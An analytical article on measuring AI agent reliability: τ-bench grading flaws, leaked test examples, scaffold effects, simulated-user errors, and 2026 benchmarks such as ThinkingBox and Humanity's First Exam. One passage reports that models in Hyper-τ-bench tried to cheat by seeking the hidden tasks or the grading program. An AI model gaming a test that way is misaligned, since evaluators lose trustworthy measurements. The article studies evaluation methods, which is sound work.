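The grading program worked as intended when Zhang and colleagues tested it. It gave full marks to a replayed successful conversation and zero when they corrupted a database entry or a required answer. But it can't distinguish an agent that left the database alone because it understood the policy from one that did nothing. Correcting the answer keys does not solve this. In at least three of the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, the key used to require a change to the database and now requires that it stay unchanged, so an empty answer can pass unless the task also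 requires specific information. A grader could rule out empty answers by checking that the agent looked up the reservation and told the customer why it refused.

### Leaked examples and a policy loophole

The Princeton leaderboard originally included a few-shot scaffold for τ-bench, which shows the model some solved examples before it starts. The scaffold's example file contained tasks from the test set. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they found the leak by having a language model inspect their run logs, after they had paid for the evaluations. They excluded the scaffold from their analysis, and its results were removed from the leaderboard on December 8, 2025.

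Leaked answers make an agent look more reliable than it is, because they inflate pass^k more than pass^1 on tasks the agent would otherwise solve only some of the time. If a leaked example raises an agent's success rate on a task from 50% to 100%, pass^1 on that task doubles, while pass^4 rises from 6% to 100%.

The benchmark can also penalize an unexpected solution. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but allows customers to upgrade to a better cabin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used this loophole, upgrading a customer first and then changing the flight. The benchmark marked it wrong because the answer key expected a refusal. It's debatable whether the airline would welcome this solution, but the model didn't misunderstand the rules. Cuadron and colleagues' corrected answer key for one task treats upgrading before a change as the proper procedure.

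If an agent finds such a loophole every time, it loses as much on pass^1 as on pass^k. If it finds the loophole in half of its trials and refuses in the rest, the task scores 50% on pass^1 but only 6% on pass^4. An agent just capable enough to find the loophole occasionally therefore looks less reliable than one that never finds it.

### How the scaffold changes the score

A τ-bench score depends on both the model and its scaffold. On the Princeton leaderboard, OpenAI's o4-mini with high reasoning effort scored 56% with a tool-calling scaffold made for the benchmark and 18% with a general-purpose one. That is a difference of 19 tasks out of 50, or about four standard errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and 44% with the same two scaffolds, a gap that could be due to chance.

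In a September 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues tested three models with the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. The same model's success rate varied by up to 26.7 points between scaffolds, and so did the models' ranking. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. However, each model ran only 15 tasks per scaffold, once each, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant. One scaffold was few-shot, and if its examples came from the same file as those on the Princeton leaderboard, leaked answers could have added to the shifts. The Princeton result for o4-mini is better evidence that the scaffold matters.

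SABER, the method Cuadron and colleagues were testing when they found the errors, is also an addition to the scaffold. Before the agent changes the database, SABER reminds it of the relevant rules and asks the simulated customer to confirm the change. It also shortens the conversation history. SABER raised GPT-5's score from 45.3% to 62.6% on the original airline tasks, but only from 78.9% to 82.0% on the corrected tasks. Asking for confirmation may have helped mainly by clearing up ambiguous instructions, such as which card to use. Qwen's results do not fit this explanation, since it gained 20 points on the corrected tasks and 14 on the original ones.

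Small technical choices also affect scores. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the official τ²-bench program deletes this reasoning between steps. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning written since the customer's last message raised its audio model's scores by 3 to 5 points. The paper published the higher scores and disclosed the change. Pass^k would magnify such a gain. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 90% to 94%, its pass^4 rises from 66% to 78%.

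Sierra set up a more detailed public leaderboard after τ²-bench, partly because developers rarely shared their prompts, settings and computing budgets (*𝜏-Bench leaderboard*). Each entry now links to its experimental details, and Sierra marks an entry as verified if it includes complete records of the conversations. Readers can see which scaffold a team used, although entries with different scaffolds still aren't directly comparable.

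### Errors by the simulated user

The language model that plays the customer can forget a preference, get a sum wrong or end the conversation too early. The wiki article summarizes the τ²-bench paper's manual review of 100 airline and 50 retail conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. The reviewers considered a mistake critical to whether the task could be completed in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones.

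These errors are the clearest example of a fault whose effect compounds with k. If critical errors occurred at random in airline trials and always caused failure, an otherwise perfect agent would score 87% on pass^1, 57% on pass^4 and 33% on pass^8. Critical errors may not always cause failure, and some tasks probably provoke more of them than others. Either would reduce the effect on pass^k.

Published results are also harder to compare because they use different simulated users. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4, Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the agents they tested. None of these experiments varied only the simulated user, so they don't show how much the choice affects scores. An organizer could measure this by running the same agents with two or three simulated users.

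### Training on similar tasks

Once a benchmark's tasks, tools and grading programs are public, developers can use them to train models. *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking with a user over several turns, which is what τ-bench tests. The method is evaluated on τ-bench, τ²-bench and 800 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-V3, which tests tool use in a different format. In the 2026 paper *WRIT*, described earlier, a small model trained on generated conversations beat the best alternative by 12 points of pass^4 on τ²-bench tasks.

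Sierra now supports this kind of training directly. The τ³-bench documentation describes a reinforcement learning interface with separate training and test tasks. According to the documentation, people who only want to evaluate an agent should use the complete task set. Developers who have trained on the training tasks should report results on only the test tasks, because the complete set includes tasks the model was trained on.

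Training can raise an agent's pass^k by making it more reliable in general or by familiarizing it with one airline's rules and one shop's database. The score doesn't show which happened, just as it doesn't show whether a software fix came from memorization or real skill.

New tasks in the same domains would show whether a model had memorized particular answers, but not whether it had only learned that domain's policy. A new domain is a harder test. When the banking domain launched, Sierra found that leading models scored at most 25.5% on it, compared with above 80% on the older domains. Part of the drop came from having to search for documents, but models given the right documents still succeeded only about 40% of the time. The rest of the gap may mean that the models knew the older domains too well, or that banking is harder, since its tasks require 9.5 tool calls on average and as many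 as 33.

Hidden tasks offer better protection against memorization. In Hyper-τ-bench, a model builds a customer-service agent, which Sierra then tests on tasks the model has never seen. In 17% to 42% of runs, the models tried at least once to cheat, for example by looking for the hidden tasks or the grading program. None succeeded, but the attempts show that keeping tasks out of the training data is not enough if a model can find them during the test.

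An experiment from the original study could help detect whether a model learned the benchmark's rules in training. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, and its airline score fell by more than 20 points. Its retail score fell much less, because most of the retail rules are common sense. A newer model that kept a high airline score without the policy would probably have learned the rules in training. Another test would be to change a few rules, such as the baggage allowance, and correct the answer keys to match. A reliable agent should follow the new rules in every trial, while one that had learned the original rules would sometimes apply those instead.

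## Benchmarks of 2026 designed around repeated success

Sierra published pass^k for τ-bench, but most teams competed on average score. In 2026, researchers at Princeton University, Microsoft and Google DeepMind each designed a benchmark around repeated success. Their results can show whether a strict score adds any information to an average.

### Princeton's twelve measures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models on two benchmarks: τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions that take web searches and other tools to answer. The researchers took their idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators don't certify a system on its average performance. They defined twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

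| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, after changes to data formats, and after rewording of the instructions, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined measure (the Brier score) |
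| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, and how mild the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the one closest to pass^k. If a share p of the runs of a task succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the measure is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if 80% succeed, and 0 if half do. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets full marks. Expanding the square gives

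outcome consistency = 1 − 4 · (pass^1 − pass^2)

so it contains nothing that the average and pass^2 don't already show. With few runs it also flatters erratic agents. One that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it will average 0.2. (The airline figures on Princeton's website, described earlier, all correspond to whole numbers of tasks. This formula guarantees that only with two runs per task, so they may come from a simpler all-or-nothing version.)

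The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The researchers treat safety as a separate hard limit because including it in the average would hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, each time with the most severe consequences, would still have a safety score of 0.99, so the violations would barely lower the overall score.

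Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends that developers make reliability an explicit goal, on the grounds that calibration and safety improved once developers worked on them. But the overall reliability score would be a poor target by itself. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks. It behaves identically at the same cost on every run, so its consistency is 1. Faults and rewordings don't affect it, so its robustness is also 1. If it always states a confidence of 38%, its predictability is 0.76 and its overall reliability is 0.92. A leaderboard would need a minimum accuracy, or at least a column for accuracy, to keep such an agent from the top.

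The main finding was that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on structured tasks and barely at all on open-ended ones. Part of this lag comes from how the measures work. When an agent improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the agent reaches 90%. According to Princeton University, most models also score near the maximum on handling tool faults and changed data formats, so those two measures have little room to rise. But outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total and those two measures another two ninths, so they can't explain the whole lag. Agents also remained sensitive to the wording of instructions, and their use of time and money varied a lot from run to run.

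### ThinkingBox and its 20 trials per task

Microsoft's ThinkingBox repeats each task far more often, with 20 attempts per model. Li and colleagues wrote 507 tasks for five fictional organizations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A program compares the final database with the one correct result and fails the trial if anything is missing, wrong or extra. Reviewers checked that an agent cannot pass by doing nothing, as it can on some of τ-bench's airline tasks. In all but 30 tasks, however, the grader ignores what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly and still pass.

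The 18 models include three pairs with nearly the same average:

| Model | Average success | Published pass^20 | Tasks solved in all 20 trials | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 (21%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 (9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 (29%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 (6%) |
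| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.9% | 3.8% | 12 (2.4%) | 109 (21%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 70 (13.8%) | 222 (44%) |

Within each pair, the averages differ by about one point, which is less than the noise, but the numbers of tasks solved every time differ by more than six standard errors, even if the two models' results are uncorrelated. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on the average and second on pass^20. The strict score clearly adds information for these models, because readers can't tell from the average which model in a pair is steadier.

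Across all 18 models, the two rankings still agree closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. Weak models do badly on both scores, and most of the others move by only a place or two. The difference matters much more to a buyer choosing among the leading models than to someone who wants a rough picture of the field.

The less consistent model in a pair can still be the better one. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra, so a company that could detect failures and retry would get more out of Kimi-K3. But failures are hard to detect. In a sample covering 12 models, 81% of failed trials ended normally after the agent had changed something in the database, and most of these would have looked like finished work to the customer.

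The published pass^20 figures need correcting before they are compared. As described earlier, Li and colleagues used the plug-in estimate, which gives partial credit for tasks with a few failures. GPT-5.2 therefore has a pass^20 of 11.75%, although it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 trials. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, because its 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507. The plug-in formula could give that result only if none of the model's 160 tasks with mixed results had 16 to 19 successes, yet it averaged 60% on those tasks, so its figure probably comes from the unbiased estimate. If so, the published gap of 0.6 points between Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mixes two formulas. By the count of perfect tasks, the gap is two points, which is still well within the noise.

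Random faults are another concern with so many trials, because the grading program counts a server error as a failure. Li and colleagues audited 9,157 conversations and found that 63 (0.7%) ended in technical errors. If that rate applied to every task, a perfect agent would average 99.3% but have a pass^20 of 87%.

The simulated customer may also have been less reliable with some models than with others. In the same audit, two language models flagged 1.7% of the customer's messages to Claude Opus 5 as unsupported by the instructions, compared with 10.4% of those to GPT-5.4. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of such flags, and an agent may lead the customer to invent details by asking for ones it doesn't have. Still, the customer's unsupported messages could have caused some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency.

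### Humanity's First Exam and its families of questions

Google DeepMind applied the same idea to single questions in November 2026. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts that most people can answer. In one, the model sees a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

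*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a strict score, family pass^4, which credits a model for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, making 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would score about 61%. The five models scored far higher because their errors are concentrated in a small share of the families.

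The score doesn't show what kind of errors these are. If a model always got 97% of the prompts right and always got the other 3% wrong, with the failed prompts scattered at random across families, its family score would be 88.5%. A model that was perfect on 86% of families and right 79% of the time on every prompt in the others would also average 97%, with a family score of 86%. The two models would need different remedies, because the first lacks some abilities completely, while the second has them but uses them unreliably. Pass^4 calculated for single prompts instead of families would distinguish the two, since the first would score 97% and the second 91%.

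Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Since 58% of the prompts include a picture, errors were about twice as common on those prompts as on text-only ones.

The strict score changes the order at the top very little compared with ThinkingBox. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both scores, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. The strict score mostly widens the range of results from two points to 12. This makes a leaderboard easier to read but not necessarily more precise, because the noise grows too. With 136 families, the standard error of a score near 86% is about 3 points. The gap between first and fifth place is almost three times its standard error if their results are uncorrelated, but neighboring places could easily swap.

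### Prompts chosen because a model had failed

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five older models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required "shock value", meaning a failure had to look absurd for so capable a model. Both rules make failures more common in the test than in ordinary use, so the 96% to 98% is not the tested models' success rate on everyday questions.

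This kind of screening lets in some easy prompts by chance. Suppose all five models answer an easy question correctly 98% of the time. The chance of at least one error in their 20 tries is 33%, so about a third of such questions would qualify. The models would then do well on them in the real test, so the measured failure rate depends partly on how many of these questions the set contains.

It may also have favored some companies. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit weaknesses from their predecessors, the next Gemini is more likely than a GPT to fail a prompt that only a Gemini model had failed. OpenAI had the fewest models on the panel, and its models took the top two places on single tries, though they may simply be better. Comparing each company's results on seeds that its own models had failed with its results on the other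 seeds would help distinguish the two explanations.

The questions are also harder for people than the name suggests. Each seed was included only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, less than the leading models. If human errors were independent, that average would give a family score of 21%. People's errors probably aren't independent either, so we can't infer much from this figure about how a person would do, but people wouldn't necessarily get all 16 answers right, even on questions considered easy for humans.

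### Whether capability is enough

Inconsistency might disappear once models become capable enough, and it must as their average success rate approaches 100%. No matter how failures are distributed, the probability that k trials all succeed is at least 1 − kp, where p is the average failure rate. With an average success rate of 99.9%, pass^20 is at least 98%.

The Princeton researchers reply that reliability and capability are separate properties, and that a less capable agent can be very reliable within its limits. They point to the slow gains over 24 months and to the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They argue that a larger model's runs vary more because it has more ways to go about a task.

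The finding about small models is weaker than it looks, because outcome consistency favors weak agents. An agent that averages 10% can't score below 0.64, while one that averages 50% can score 0. ThinkingBox supports the Princeton view better because it includes pairs of models with equal averages. Its results for successive OpenAI models also support that view. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6-sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average fell from 65% to 62% to 58%, while the number of tasks solved every time went from 128 to 82 to 231. But from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, both numbers rose sharply.

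Greater capability eventually brings reliability, but only when a model's average score is extremely high. To guarantee a family score of 95% on Humanity's First Exam, a model would need to score about 99.7% on single tries. The leading models score 96% to 98%, on questions a child could follow, and the best average on ThinkingBox is 66.5%. At those levels, two models with the same average can still differ greatly in how often they repeat a success.

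### Hidden, varied and generated items

Humanity's First Exam limits contamination and test-set reuse mainly by keeping most of its prompts secret. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the 544 prompts are private and 112 are public. However, anyone who tests a model through its maker's servers has to send the private prompts to those servers.

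The published score covers all 544 prompts, including the public ones. If the public prompts make up 28 whole families, a model that starts at 86% and learns all of them perfectly would gain about 3 points, enough to overtake the model ranked just above it. Separate scores for public and private families would be only a rough check, because with so few public families, the gap between the two scores would have to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant.

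Variations protect against a narrower problem, which is a model memorizing the answer to one prompt. Such a model will fail when the objects change, and it then loses credit for the whole family of variations. But a model will pass if it has practiced many puzzles of the same type, and whether that counts as overfitting or as learning to count is a matter of opinion.

Princeton University recommends generating test items automatically, for instance by renaming data fields, reordering a tool's responses or injecting faults. Organizers can then produce new tasks for every round instead of keeping a fixed list secret. But developers can train on the generator, as they can with ComtradeBench.

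Running more trials does not protect a benchmark against memorization, because an agent that has memorized a task will pass every trial. ThinkingBox relies on repeated trials and has little protection against memorization, because Li and colleagues released the tasks, the sandbox (the simulated companies with their tools and grading program) and a training framework together.

Li and colleagues also used the sandbox for training. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on 187 tasks that are not in the test. A trial earned a reward if the grading program passed it. The model's average rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, a gain of about four standard errors. They note that this puts it above GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, though its lead over GPT-6 Astra is less than one standard error.

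The gain can't come from memorized answers, because the training tasks were different. But the model was trained with the same kind of simulated customer, the same tool interface and the same strict grading, all of which were new to the models it was compared with. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with ThinkingBox rather than broader skill. The gain was largest at the bank's help desk (14.5 points) and smallest in the online shop (3.9 points), but either explanation fits this pattern, since models already know a lot about online shops. Testing the trained model on another customer-service benchmark would help show which is right. It is also unclear whether training made the model more consistent or only raised its average success rate, because the table of pass^20 results leaves out the trained models.

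Humanity's First Exam gets new questions from a public contest. Google is running it until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. This will keep the test difficult, but it again selects questions that models fail, this time using newer models. A drop in scores on the next version would therefore not show that models had become less reliable.

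### The cost of repeated trials

ThinkingBox runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, for a total of 10,140 conversations per model. Based on the published averages, these use roughly 4 billion tokens (word fragments) for Claude Opus 5 and 1.5 billion for GPT-5.4. The totals are so large because a model processes the accumulated conversation and its tool descriptions at every turn. Humanity's First Exam requires far less computation, with six short answers to each of 544 prompts. Princeton's robustness measures require another pass through the tasks for every type of disturbance.

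Most of this spending does little to make the average more precise. One trial per task would give a standard error of about 2.2 points for both Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Twenty trials reduce it to 1.6 points for Kimi-K3 and only to 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

Even the difference in consistency between these two models would have shown up with just two trials per task, at a tenth of the cost. Their published standard errors imply that two trials of the same task end differently about 26% of the time for Kimi-K3 and 7% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 would therefore have had mixed results on about 130 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on fewer than 40, a gap of about eight standard errors. On Princeton's outcome consistency metric, the two models would score about 0.48 and 0.86.

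Running many trials is worthwhile when failures are rare. An agent with a 95% chance of success on a task will pass two trials out of two 90% of the time, so a short test barely separates it from a perfect agent. It will pass 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time. SWE Atlas, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents, reports pass^3 as a compromise between few trials and many. The same agent would pass all three trials 86% of the time, and one with an 80% chance of success would do so 51% of the time. Pass^3 is therefore useful for identifying agents that fail often, but it is a poor way to rank agents that rarely fail.

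An organizer who wants only the share of tasks solved in every trial can also stop repeating a task after the first failure. The 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never solved would have taken one trial each instead of 20, which alone would have saved more than a quarter of the conversations. But the organizer could no longer calculate pass@k or a simple average from the remaining data, so readers couldn't tell whether an agent that failed a task would have failed it once or every time.
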